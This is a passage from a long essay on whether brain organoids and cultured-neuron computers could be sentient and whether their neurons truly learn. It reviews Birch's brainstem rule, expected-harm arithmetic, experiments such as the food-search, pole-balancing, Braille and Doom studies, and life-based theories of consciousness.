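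To decide which theories are credible, Birch lists five positions on what sentience requires, from the most restrictive to the least:

1. Brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. The neocortex, which only mammals have.
3. The neocortex in mammals, or a structure that does a similar job in other animals, such as the pallium in birds.
4. Structures beneath the cortex, especially the midbrain at the top of the brainstem, which all vertebrates have.
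5. Those same structures, or ones that do a similar job in other animals, such as the central complex in insects.

Birch thinks scientists who disagree about which position is right could still agree to take all five seriously and to set aside more extreme views. Requiring language for sentience would be too restrictive, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can later describe what they experienced, while attributing sentience to a spinal cord on its own would be too permissive. He also sets aside the full version of integrated information theory, which he thinks would imply that even kidney organoids are conscious and which he considers unsupported by evidence. Its defenders would dispute this. He admits that deciding what it would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement.

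### Why a small organoid could matter more than a large one

Defenders of all five positions can agree that a human being without a working brainstem isn't sentient, but for different reasons. According to Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, mechanisms at the top of the brainstem can produce basic feelings without a cortex. Theorists who emphasise the cortex usually think the brainstem makes experience possible but doesn't help generate it.

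Birch uses this agreement to propose a "brainstem rule". An organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops, or grows connections into, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The brainstem has to include the midbrain, though an artificial device that did the same job would also count.

Suppose one laboratory grows an unconnected ball of cortex with ten million neurons. Another grows an organoid with one million neurons, including a midbrain that sends the tissue to sleep and wakes it up. The ball of cortex has more of the tissue associated with human intelligence, but even theorists who emphasise the cortex would mostly expect it to be unconscious, with nothing to wake it. The smaller organoid might have everything that Merker, Panksepp and Solms think sentience needs, so Birch would take precautions for it first. People who think the midbrain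 is enough for sentience usually worry about a wide range of animals, but they have little reason to worry about an organoid made only of cortex.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the ball of cortex feels nothing, because Birch leaves open other ways of becoming a sentience candidate. He also doesn't limit the rule to brainstems grown from human cells. In a 2019 experiment, organoids grew connections into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. A later experiment might connect organoids to a living mouse brainstem instead.

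The rule could also apply to a cultured-neuron processor. Engineers might write software that raises and lowers a culture's activity in a daily cycle to keep the cells healthy. This software would be an artificial brainstem rather than only a timer if it regulated arousal, but it isn't clear what arousal would mean in a flat layer of neurons.

Croxford and Bayne could object that every known sentient creature with a midbrain also grew up with a body. This includes children with hydranencephaly, who have little or no cortex and whom Birch regards as sentience candidates. Birch agrees that people should be sceptical by default about sentience in tissue outside an animal. But he thinks the evidence that destroying the brainstem ends sentience doesn't justify similar confidence that a working brainstem without a body would not be sentient.

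### What the honeybee comparison shows

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to guide organoid research. According to Brie Linkenhoker's report of the meeting, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, today's organoids can contain one to two million neurons. The report compares them with honeybees, which scientists increasingly regard as potentially sentient even though they have fewer neurons than some complex organoids. Birch makes the same comparison and says a bee has about a million neurons.

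The comparison with bees is a good answer to the claim that organoids are too small to feel anything. If a bee might be sentient with a million neurons, a million isn't obviously too few. But this doesn't make an organoid as likely to be sentient as a bee, whose neurons form a brain that combines information from several senses and controls a body.

Neuron counts can be a misleading guide to consciousness. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally, and Birch finds no evidence that it generates experience.

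Organoids also vary widely in neuron count, from the small ones grown at Johns Hopkins to those with the tens of millions of neurons that Wood and colleagues give as typical. A CL1 may have nearly as many neurons as a bee, but it has little else in common with a bee's brain.

According to Linkenhoker's report, the comparison is a reason to keep monitoring organoids as they grow, not evidence that they are sentient now. The report describes current organoids as unlikely to be sentient, partly because they lack connections between the thalamus and cortex.

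### A worked example of expected harm

A small chance of suffering may matter more when a company runs a very large number of units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cultured-neuron processor has a one in 1,000 chance of being able to suffer. Suppose also that a unit that can suffer does so all the time, a tenth as intensely as a mouse in pain. The expected harm is then

E = p × w × N

where p is the probability that a unit can suffer, w is the intensity of its suffering compared with the mouse's, and N is the number of units. E is measured in mice in constant pain. The table keeps w at one tenth and shows how the result changes with p and N.

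| Chance that a unit can suffer | 20 units | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 mice | 10 mice | 10,000 mice |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 mice | 0.1 mice | 100 mice |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 mice | 0.0001 mice | 0.1 mice |

If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm from a rack of 20 units seems too small to worry about. Even the 1,000 units that DayOne has discussed would be equivalent to only a tenth of a mouse in constant pain. But a million units would be equivalent to keeping 100 mice in constant pain, which most people would want someone to justify. The expected harm grows in proportion to the number of units even if the tissue never changes, so the number of units a company plans to run matters morally, as well as the biology of the tissue.

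However, the result depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody has measured the probability that a culture can suffer, and the table's estimates for a million units range from a tenth of a mouse to 10,000 mice. The intensity figure is just as uncertain. It is also unclear how to count the units, since the 15 linked CL1s in a HIVE might contain 15 possible subjects, one, or none.

The average also leaves out how the risk is distributed. The units are so similar that if one can suffer, nearly all of them probably can. An expected harm of 100 mice therefore means roughly a 99.9% chance of no suffering and a 0.1% chance of suffering equivalent to 100,000 mice in constant pain. Some people would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of something so bad, while others wouldn't hold back an industry because of it, and the calculation can't settle who is right.

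Birch doubts that people can agree on precise probabilities of sentience in organoids. He would ask ethics committees to weigh the risks in broad terms instead, for example when deciding whether a clear harm to mice is easier to justify than a speculative harm to organoids.

### Plants, yeast and software

Without some threshold, the same arithmetic would require precautions for almost everything. If a yeast cell had a one in a billion chance of being able to suffer, a trillion yeast cells would contain an expected thousand sufferers. Software is an even harder case, because a company can copy a program far more cheaply than it can grow neurons. Croxford and Bayne require reasonable suspicion partly in response to this problem.

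Birch avoids this problem by deciding which things are sentience candidates before anyone multiplies a chance of sentience by a number of individuals. On all five positions he lists, sentience requires a brain or something like part of one, so plants and yeast don't qualify, however many there are. Because the list is about nervous systems, it doesn't settle what to do about software.

Niikawa and colleagues reply that their principle is for resolving ethical worries people already have, and that nobody seriously worries about amoebas. They add that an amoeba could be conscious without feeling good or bad, and that people could withdraw the principle if it became too burdensome. But it seems wrong to let protection depend on whether anyone is already worried, since people have often overlooked suffering in animals they didn't care about. Browning and Veit propose a better approach: developing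 uniform standards for animals, embryos, organoids and AI. A critic could then check whether a threshold that protects organoids would also protect things its supporters want to leave out.

### The cost of delay

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, would accept the risk of suffering for the sake of patients. He argues that good treatments for brain disorders will need increasingly realistic assembloids, and that some experiments may have to induce stress in the tissue. He compares researchers to blindfolded players of the party game in his title, because they can't tell whether they are hurting anything. They could deliberately create conscious organoids to learn at what point consciousness arises and then stay below it, but McKeown thinks medicine would need tissue beyond that point anyway. He therefore wouldn't require researchers to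 stop if an organoid became conscious. He concedes that this puts human welfare first and is open to the charge of speciesism, the unjustified favouring of one's own species.

The patient advocates at Asilomar didn't want research to slow down either. They spoke for families affected by conditions such as Rett syndrome and Alzheimer's disease, which have few effective treatments. But they wanted strong oversight, because the field could lose its funding and public support after an ethical failure.

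Too much caution could also harm laboratory animals. If a committee blocks an experiment on organoids that might be sentient, researchers may do it on mice, which certainly are. In the invented example, the expected suffering of 1,000 units with a one in 1,000 chance of suffering is a tenth of that of one mouse in constant pain. Using 50 such mice instead would multiply it by 500. Birch would therefore restrict only organoids that are sentience candidates, and leave researchers free to use simpler neural organoids and organoids that model other organs.

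Recent proposals also try to avoid both banning the research and ignoring the risk. Huang and colleagues recommend graded safeguards that change over time and stay proportionate to the risk. They also warn of "ethics dumping", in which researchers move contested work to countries with weaker rules. Wood and colleagues ask for continuing assessment of the moral implications, but deliberately leave open which kinds of experience would matter. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that there is no shared understanding of where the red lines should lie.

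The case for accepting some risk is strongest in medicine, and it doesn't automatically extend to computing. Fraud detection is one proposed use of the CL1, but ordinary chips can already do it. If the tissue in a CL1 became complex enough that it might be conscious, using it to detect fraud would fail Koplin and Savulescu's test, which requires that non-sentient material can't do the job, though using the same tissue to study Alzheimer's disease might pass.

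## Whether the neurons learn or the equipment does the work

Using human neurons in a computer is easier to justify if they do something an ordinary chip can't. Cortical Labs says the neurons learn from less data and use less energy than chips do. But neurons in a dish never perform a task by themselves. Software turns the task into electrical pulses and the neurons' spikes into actions, and people choose the electrodes, the pulse rates and sometimes which results to count. When the score rises, the neurons, the software or any of these choices could be the reason.

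### Three places where improvement can arise

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describe each step of a task as a chain of functions. In simplified form:

yₜ = d(bₜ(e(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the information about the task at step t. The function e encodes it as pulses, bₜ is whatever the tissue does with them, and d decodes the resulting spikes into an action, yₜ.

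If the tissue improves, bₜ changes so that the same pulses produce more useful spikes. This is usually what people mean when they say that neurons have learned. If the software improves, a program has adjusted e or d during the task. The experimenter can also try many versions of e and d, or many cultures, and report the ones that did well, which raises the reported score even if neither the tissue nor the software improved.

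Experimenters used cultured neurons to control simulated bodies long before the Pong experiment. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes a culture that Steve Potter's group linked to a simulated animal, and a later culture that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft and got better at keeping it steady. In other experiments, the software did the learning. In *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks*, a program learned when to stimulate cultures to get a strong response before a spontaneous burst interrupted. The program improved with all 11 networks, though the neurons had no task to learn.

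A closed loop can also work without any learning. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes human brain organoids connected to a four-legged robot. When the robot detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, the system shone light on the tissue in a pattern the designers had chosen in advance.

### One step in a search for food

Zhou and colleagues gave their cultures a simulated search for food on a grid of six squares by six. At each step the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor gives the direction in which the smell of food is strongest: x is −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and 1 for right or behind. The software converts this number into a pulse rate:

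F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x + 1) / 2

In one successful setting, food on the left produced the minimum of 4 pulses a second, food straight ahead produced 32, and food on the right or behind produced the maximum of 60.

If the food is straight ahead, the software sends 32 pulses a second for two seconds to every electrode in a patch at the centre of the chip. Neurons there fire, and the activity spreads outwards. Three other patches, all equally far from the centre, stand for the three actions. The software counts the spikes in each and takes the action whose patch has the highest count relative to its activity before the game. If that action is "forward", the agent moves closer and the smell gets stronger. The neurons then receive five short, regular bursts of pulses over four seconds. If the smell does not get stronger, they receive four seconds of random pulses instead, much as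 DishBrain's cultures did after a miss.

The rate of incoming pulses is the culture's only information about where the food is, but the action depends on where its neurons fire. Nothing in the software links pulse rate to firing location, and the rules for encoding and decoding don't change during a trial. Any improvement within a trial should therefore come from the tissue.

However, the strength of the smell depends only on the distance to the food, which doesn't change when turning on the spot, so a correct turn apparently brings random pulses, just as a wrong one does. Only a move forward can bring the regular bursts.

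### From 1,296 settings to 12

The team varied six features of the stimulation: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the current, the width of each pulse, and two that set the speed of the game. They tried three or four values of each, which gave 1,296 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Over the whole study, 26 cultures played for about 4,000 hours.

The team tested the full set of combinations on sixteen cultures in games of 30 steps. It then cut the list to 64 combinations and ran each four times on ten other cultures. Half of the ten played a single game of 150 steps, and the rest played five games of 30 steps with two-minute breaks. The first sixteen cultures started with about 200,000 neurons each. The other ten probably started with half as many, because the team left out the hippocampal cells. These numbers fit the lower of the published figures for a CL1.

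Twelve combinations consistently beat the baselines. In one baseline, the software played the game using recordings of a culture's spontaneous activity, which couldn't respond to the smell. With the best settings, living cultures scored 3.6 times as much as this baseline in the long game and 5.6 times as much over the five short ones. They also scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much, respectively, as a Deep Q-Network, a small artificial neural network that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

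To find out what had changed, Zhou and colleagues measured how often the action matched the smell, such as going forward when the food was ahead. Actions chosen at random would match a third of the time.

| Recordings from the five short games | Match in first game | Match in fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the patches' actions shuffled | 32% | 29% |
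| Chips with fluid but no cells | 7% | 9% |

The chips without cells show that the electronics couldn't solve the task alone. But they are a weak control because they did far worse than random choice. For the shuffled control, the team replayed the spikes from the best recordings but changed which patch stood for which action. The improvement disappeared, so it depended on where the neurons fired, not only on how much they fired.

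When Zhou and colleagues swapped only left and right, about two thirds of the improvement remained. They concluded that the cultures mainly learned when to go forward. This fits the feedback, which never rewarded a good turn.

### Whether luck could produce the same result

With 1,296 combinations of settings, some would do well by luck. If random spikes pass a test one time in a hundred, about 13 combinations should pass it even if the neurons contribute nothing.

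The shuffled control doesn't remove this problem, because it uses recordings that the team had already picked for their high scores. If 1,000 people each guess 100 coin tosses and an experimenter keeps the ten best guessers, their guesses will match the tosses well over half the time. If the experimenter then swaps heads and tails in the record, the match disappears, even though none of the guessers could predict the tosses.

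Luck of this kind doesn't easily explain why the match rose from 39% to 53%, since it should help the first game as much as the fifth. Drift might explain the rise. If each culture's firing drifts into some habit over the five games, a few of those habits will happen to suit the task and others won't. Ranking the recordings by score would then put cultures that seemed to improve at the top and cultures that got worse at the bottom, even if cultures had no general tendency to improve. The worst cultures did get worse. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as adaptation in an unhelpful direction, but drift would produce much the same pattern.

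The food also appeared in the same sequence of places in every game, so a culture could score higher by falling into a pattern of movement that suited the layout. The match with the smell is therefore a better measure than the score, though a lucky route might raise the match too.

Other features of the study make pure luck less likely. The 64 shortlisted settings had to work on cultures that had played no part in choosing them, and the team found that learning carried over to different cultures in later sessions. The 12 winners are also closely related. They are all the combinations of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two game speeds, with everything else the same, whereas lucky winners would probably be scattered among the 64. (A neat block would also result if the team had picked the best value of each feature separately.)

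Effects carried over between trials are harder to exclude. The breaks between trials and between games were both two minutes, so a culture might still have been reacting to the previous setting when it started the next. Zhou and colleagues varied the order of the settings to avoid favouring any of them, but they acknowledge that carry-over remains possible. The best cultures began to improve only in the third game, and this delay might be due to slow learning or partly to recovery from the previous trial.

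This is fairly good evidence that some cultures changed in ways that helped them find food, but much weaker evidence about how reliably a new culture would do so. A stronger study would fix the 12 settings in advance, test them on new cultures and include every recording in the results.

### A rival with 150 steps to learn

The Deep Q-Network also benefited from selection, since the team tried about 9,500 configurations. Its main handicap was having only 150 steps, the same number as the cultures. It learned from each experience only once, whereas programs of this type normally store their experiences and reuse them many times.

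With more practice it caught up, but it needed at least 20 games, or 600 steps, to match the score the cultures reached after five. Given up to 1,000 games, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score. The cultures might have kept improving too, but the team didn't run them for that long.

The cultures therefore gained more from each step than this network did. Other software might do better than either. There are only three possible smells and three actions, so a program could learn the task with a table of nine numbers, and a programmer could write a rule for approaching the smell in a few lines. Zhou and colleagues left such methods out because they wanted a comparison with more complex learning dynamics. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand how the cultures learn, but the margins of 1.18 and 1.25 don't show an advantage over the best software for the task.

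### Organoids that balance a pole

The best-known learning experiment with organoids used mouse tissue. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues had organoids balance a simulated pole hinged to a moving cart. The pole's lean set the rate of the pulses sent to two input neurons, and the spikes of two output neurons pushed the cart. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

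If the last five attempts were worse on average than the last twenty, the software sent training pulses to neurons that were neither inputs nor outputs. In "adaptive" training, a reinforcement-learning program chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvements. In "random" training, the software picked neurons by chance, and in a third condition it sent no training pulses. The organoids practised for 15 minutes and then rested for 45. A practice period counted as proficient if at least one attempt in ten lasted more than about 20 seconds, a standard based on the top 1% of results from a simulated random controller.

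UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which describes the *Cell Reports* version of the paper, says organoids succeeded 46% of the time with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training. These figures probably overstate the difference. In the December 2024 version of the paper, a success rate of about 45% came from experiments that used only adaptive training. When the team alternated adaptive, random and no training in the same experiments, the success rates were 22.8%, 4.4% and 2.3%, respectively. In that direct comparison, the success rate with adaptive training was about five times the rate with random training, not ten. The data set that Robbins (2025) released covers 19 organoids and 432 practice periods, so the result rests on many trials but relatively few organoids.

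Adaptive and random training also differed in how many neurons they stimulated in a row, two for adaptive and five for random. Some of adaptive training's advantage might come from stimulating fewer cells, so random pairs would have been a cleaner comparison.

The experimenters also influenced performance by selecting the input and output neurons by hand, preferring pairs in which stimulating one neuron reliably made the other fire. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first practice period, they chose different neurons. Across 30 experiments, the strength of these direct connections accounted for about 45% of the variation in the best performance. This selection should have helped all three conditions, so it doesn't explain why adaptive training worked better. But the success rates are for carefully chosen circuits, and an organoid with randomly chosen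 input and output neurons would probably do worse.

It is less clear whether the tissue or the program did the learning. The reinforcement-learning program never moved the cart, so it could improve the results only through the tissue. Ash Robbins compares the program to a coach who tells the organoid to do things slightly differently. A sceptic could reply that the program learns which pulses work and the tissue only responds to them.

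The organoids' performance returned to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. That fits the radio comparison well, though short-term learning could also fade that quickly. David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, thinks lasting improvement may require more complex organoids with several brain regions.

### Software that learns to read the tissue

Some experiments train only the software that interprets the tissue's response. In reservoir computing, an engineer sends an input u into a complicated system, called the reservoir, and trains a simple readout on whatever comes out:

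y = W r(u)

Here r(u) is the reservoir's response and W is a table of weights. In the standard form of the method, training changes only W. The reservoir needs to respond to different inputs in different and repeatable ways, but it doesn't need to learn, so in principle ripples in a tank of water could serve as one.

Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai and colleagues described in 2023, used a brain organoid as the reservoir. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Braille experiment, report that Brainoware recognised spoken Japanese vowels and predicted a chaotic series of numbers. Features of the sound determined which electrodes received pulses and how strong the pulses were. The system got better with training, and other researchers have described the change as unsupervised learning in the tissue. So an organoid may be more than a fixed reservoir, but accuracy alone can't show this, because a trained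 readout can get accurate results from a fixed reservoir. One way to check is to block synaptic plasticity with a drug and see whether the improvement stops.

The Braille experiment shows how much a trained readout can do. Liu and colleagues recorded each of the 26 letters 50 times, at five pressures. Their classifier identified the letter from a single organoid's spikes 61% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for guessing. With three organoids, it was right 83% of the time. But the same type of classifier was right 82% of the time when the team gave it the stimulation pattern without any organoid.

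The letters were therefore already recognisable in the pulses. One organoid lost some of that information, and three together preserved nearly all of it. *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), the publisher's news item, reports that scientists aren't sure why three organoids did so much better than one. Three probably did better at least partly because the classifier had 24 measurements instead of eight.

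Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids made the system more robust. When they added noise, accuracy with three organoids fell to between 68% and 83%, depending on the type of noise, while accuracy without organoids fell to between 55% and 67%. However, they added the noise to the spike counts after the tissue had responded, so the organoids could not have filtered it out. The three organoids seem mainly to have given the classifier spare readings. This could be useful to an engineer, but three ordinary sensors might provide the same benefit.

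### What played Doom

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of neurons grown on a chip playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors shooting enemies. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the chip held 200,000 human neurons, and the character moved clumsily and died often.

Much more of the system could learn here than in the search for food. *DOOM Neuron*, the project's documentation, calls the neurons the "core policy", meaning the part that decides what to do. But an encoder network turned the game into pulses for the neurons, and a decoder turned their spikes into actions. R&D World reports that the encoder, the reward system and the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO ran on ordinary chips.

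The decoder could learn as well. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the developer, Sean Cole, warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the software could learn to play the game while ignoring the neurons.

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, replies that the version in the video used a simpler decoder, which calculated the action directly from the spikes:

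a = W s

Here s is the list of spike counts, W is a table of weights, and a is the list of action scores. With no spikes, every action scores zero, so this decoder can't develop a bias toward one action independently of the neurons. Cole also replaced the real spikes with random ones, or with none, and reports that learning stopped completely.

These tests show that the system needed the neurons' signals, but not that the neurons learned. The culture could have carried information from a learning encoder to a learning decoder without itself improving at the game. A more informative test would freeze the encoder and decoder partway through training and check whether play continued to improve.

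| Experiment | Tissue | Software that learned | Evidence that the tissue learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for food, Zhou and colleagues | Flat human cultures | None during a trial | Actions matched the smell more often by the fifth game |
| Pole balancing, Robbins and colleagues | Mouse organoids | The program that chose training pulses | Adaptive pulses worked better than random ones, but the gains faded |
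| Brainoware | Brain organoid | The readout | Accuracy improved, which others attribute partly to the tissue |
| Doom, Cole | Flat human culture | The encoder and decoder | The system needed real spikes, which is also true of a relay |
| Braille, Liu and colleagues | Human organoids | The classifier | None, as the experiment didn't test for learning |

### Looking for the change in the tissue

A score is only indirect evidence of learning. Biologists can also look for physical changes in the tissue. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues did this in 2025 with human organoids up to 14 weeks old (*Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*).

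The organoids had synapses and the main types of receptor that brains use to strengthen or weaken them. The tissue also switched on "immediate early genes", which respond quickly to activity and help form lasting memories. After theta-burst stimulation, short bursts of pulses that neuroscientists often use to alter synapses, the neurons showed both short-term and long-term changes in how strongly they responded.

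This makes learning in organoids more plausible, but the team measured processes that learning depends on and did not give the organoids a task. A synapse can become stronger without the tissue getting better at anything. The results suggest that neural tissue in a dish is capable of lasting change, so a lack of that capacity probably isn't why the pole-balancing skill faded, although one study used human organoids and the other mouse organoids.

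Experiments on slices of living cortex link training more closely to changes in the neural circuits. In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, researchers trained slices on stimulation patterns with different timings. Later, without any stimulation, the slices' activity followed the timing they had been trained on. This result didn't depend on a decoder's score or on choosing the best settings for a game, so the most natural explanation is that the training changed the circuits.

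None of the experiments above has yet combined all of this. Hill (2025) proposes doing so in *The Physical Basis of Prediction*, using organoids that would learn to avoid a zone, chase prey and play Pong. Before and after training, researchers would send a standard test pulse and measure how strongly the neurons downstream responded. At the end, they would stain the tissue to look for changes in its synapses. Changes that appeared in organoids given meaningful feedback, but not in those given the same pulses at times unrelated to their behaviour, would be much better evidence of learning than a rising score.

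### Energy and data with life support included

Zhou and colleagues measured the power that 67 CL1 units used over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, including the equipment that keeps the cells alive inside the unit. They contrast this with roughly 600 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor, but acknowledge that nobody can yet fairly compare the two by how much computation they perform.

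The search for food allows a rough comparison of energy use. With the successful settings, each step took 6 or 12 seconds including feedback, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. At 22.7 watts, that is about 20,000 to 41,000 joules, not counting breaks. The Deep Q-Network needed at least 600 steps to do as well, but it had only eight hidden units and doesn't need a workstation. If a laptop drawing 50 watts took ten seconds to train it, which is probably more time than it needs, the laptop would use 500 joules, 40 to 80 times less than the culture used.

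The culture also needed energy before it could play. If a unit uses power P for time t on each task, and growing the culture takes energy G, then the energy per task is

E = P × t + G / n

where n is the number of tasks the culture performs before it dies. Zhou and colleagues froze the neurons after 30 to 40 days of growth. After thawing them, they kept the cultures at 37°C for another 60 days and changed half the fluid three times a week. They don't give a value for G, which would have to include the incubators, the freezers and the production of the fluid. Most of the cultures also had their fluid changed by hand every day during the experiment, so some of the life support was human labour.

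A culture that performed many tasks would spread these costs across them, but the tissue can die early or change as it ages. FinalSpark's first organoids survived on the electrodes for only a few hours. Jordan and colleagues found that the current needed to make an organoid fire rises over its lifetime, possibly because supporting cells grow around the electrodes. A setting that works on a young organoid may therefore need adjusting a month later.

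The claim about data is better supported than the claim about energy, because the cultures needed fewer steps than the Deep Q-Network. But those steps came after a search that took thousands of hours. The search only has to be done once if the 12 settings work on new cultures and new tasks, but if each task needs its own search, most of the advantage disappears. Efficient biological computers may still be possible in future, but on these simple tasks software still uses fewer resources.

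### What learning would show about experience

If better tests confirm that the tissue learns, then cortical neurons can reorganise themselves in response to the consequences of their activity without a body or the brain's usual reward system. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who had no part in the pole-balancing study, already concludes from it that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue.

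If the neurons do learn, that would matter to people who think that only systems that use representations can be conscious. In a trained culture, firing in one patch might come to stand for "food ahead" and move the agent towards the food. That looks more like using a representation than anything that happens in an organoid left alone in a dish. However, software turns the firing into movement, so a sceptic can say that the software uses the representation and the tissue only produces it.

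Software that plays Pong is one reason not to infer experience from learning alone. Robbins and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which researchers connected a hydrogel, a lifeless water-based jelly, to a version of Pong and the hydrogel's performance improved. Anyone who infers experience from a rising score would have to attribute experience to the hydrogel too.

If learning is evidence of experience only when neurons do it, the argument depends mostly on what is special about neurons. A resting culture has the same kind of neurons as one that has learned to find food, so learning would add evidence only if it came with a kind of organisation that the resting culture lacks and that a theory connects with experience.

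The organoids' forgetting also doesn't count against their being conscious, since people with severe amnesia are conscious during conversations they may forget within minutes.

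## Whether neurons in a dish meet the life-based conditions

If experience depends on being alive, neurons on a chip are better candidates for it than a program that plays the same game. But living cells aren't enough for most life-based theories, which require a system that produces itself, makes its own boundary, regulates its own survival, and senses and acts in ways that help it survive.

No leading life-based theorist seems to have checked cultured-neuron processors against these conditions one by one. In his Noema essay, Seth says people should worry more about consciousness arising by accident in organoids than in new language models, but he doesn't work out which conditions organoids meet. The answers in the table are therefore inferences from the theorists' definitions, and some theorists might disagree.

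| Case | Produces itself | Makes its own boundary | Regulates its own survival | Senses and acts to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Yes | Yes, a membrane | Yes, within limits | To a small extent |
| Flat culture in a closed loop | Its cells do | No, the chip sets its edge | Its cells do, but a machine looks after the whole | It acts, but only on a game |
| Isolated organoid | Its cells do, and the tissue organises itself | Usually only a surface | Its cells do, but technicians look after the whole | No |
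| Organoid transplanted into an animal | Yes, as part of the animal | Yes, as part of the animal | Yes, as part of the animal | Yes, as part of the animal |
| Patient on life support | Yes | Yes | Yes, with help | Often, though some patients can't act |

### Every neuron is alive

A neuron in a dish meets Maturana and Varela's definition of life as clearly as a bacterium does. It builds its own membrane and proteins, and replaces most of the proteins within days or weeks. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, treats the living cell as the standard example of self-production, and a neuron on a chip produces itself in the same way as a neuron in a brain.

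A neuron also regulates its own activity. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano's laboratory used a drug to silence cultured rat neurons for two days, and the neurons strengthened their synapses. When another drug made them overactive, their synapses weakened and their firing returned towards its usual rate. This resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity, because a neuron that stays overactive for too long can die, and these neurons reduced their firing before that happened.

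This self-regulation doesn't always benefit the neuron. During development, neurons depend on growth factors from other cells, and many of those that receive too little self-destruct. These deaths help an animal match its neurons to the tissue they serve. So a neuron on a chip is fully alive without a body, but part of the machinery that controls whether it lives or dies evolved to serve one.

Cultured neurons also complicate Jonas's idea that a living thing has to keep going in order to exist. Zhou and colleagues froze the neurons for their food-search experiment and thawed them later, and the cells carried on. Seth contrasts living cells with programs, which can pause indefinitely, but a deep-frozen cell can wait for a long time too. Clinics freeze human embryos that later grow into people, so a pause doesn't prevent something from being alive or from becoming conscious. It does make the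 contrast with computers less sharp than Seth suggests. (Some contrast remains, because a cell survives the pause only if somebody freezes it carefully, while a computer survives being unplugged.)

### One living thing or a colony

It is harder to say whether the neurons on a chip form a living individual, as a mouse's cells do, or only a colony that people keep alive.

On Thompson's account, a system is autonomous if each of its processes helps keep another going and would run down without the rest. In an animal, for example, the heart pumps blood to the brainstem, which drives the breathing that supplies the heart with oxygen. In a CL1, the neurons die if the pump stops, but the pump keeps running without them. The neurons and their machine therefore don't form a self-producing whole, however closely the software connects them.

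The tissue comes closer to meeting the conditions if we consider it without the machine. In an organoid, supporting cells called astrocytes clear away used signalling chemicals that could otherwise poison the neurons, and the neurons' activity affects what the astrocytes do. These cells form a small network of mutual dependence. But none of the cells brings in food and oxygen for the others, as the gut and lungs do in an animal.

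The boundary is another weak point. A flat culture ends where the chip or dish does. An organoid has a surface but lacks the membranes that wrap a brain, as Jeziorski, Brandt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status*. However, Croxford and Bayne mention organoids that resemble the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid, and form a barrier that lets only some substances through.

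Laboratories sometimes cut large organoids into slices so that fluid reaches cells that would otherwise starve. The slices survive, whereas a mouse cut up this way would not. But surviving division doesn't make something a colony, because some flatworms also survive it, and a flatworm is an individual.

Cells taken from a body can also form a new unit in a dish, not just a fragment of that body. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* describes anthrobots, which are clusters of human windpipe cells that organise themselves and move around, although such cells normally stay in one place. Seth does not yet see a direct connection between anthrobots and consciousness.

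The oldest organoids can support either interpretation. Tangermann reports that Paola Arlotta of Harvard University and her colleagues grew 34 organoids and sequenced their RNA every six months over five years, far longer than the previous record of 694 days. The tissue's biological age, judged from genetic markers, increased in step with its chronological age. An organoid apparently matures on a timetable without a body to control the timing, which makes it look like more than a collection of cells.

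However, the organoids lasted five years because people kept feeding them. Tumour cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American patient, have lived in laboratories since 1951, and few people would call them an animal. Long survival in a dish is mostly evidence of good care, and it would be better evidence of self-maintenance if the tissue did more to keep itself alive.

An isolated organoid is closer to being a living individual than a flat culture is, but both are more like a colony than an animal.

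### Why the answer depends on the level

Life-based theorists disagree about whether the kind of life that matters for consciousness belongs to cells, tissues or whole organisms, and a dish of neurons can meet the condition at one level but not at another.

The individual cells in any living culture meet the life-based conditions. Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that life and sentience arose together. They think even bacteria feel, because bacteria couldn't behave so flexibly without feeling. If Reber and Baluška are right, every cell in a CL1 is sentient, whether or not the culture is playing a game. That wouldn't make the culture as a whole a subject, just as a stadium full of people isn't itself a person.

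Thompson objects that nobody has shown why flexible behaviour needs feeling. Reber and Baluška point out that anaesthetics make some single-celled organisms unresponsive, as they do people. But anaesthetics affect cells in so many ways that this is weak evidence that these organisms are sentient.

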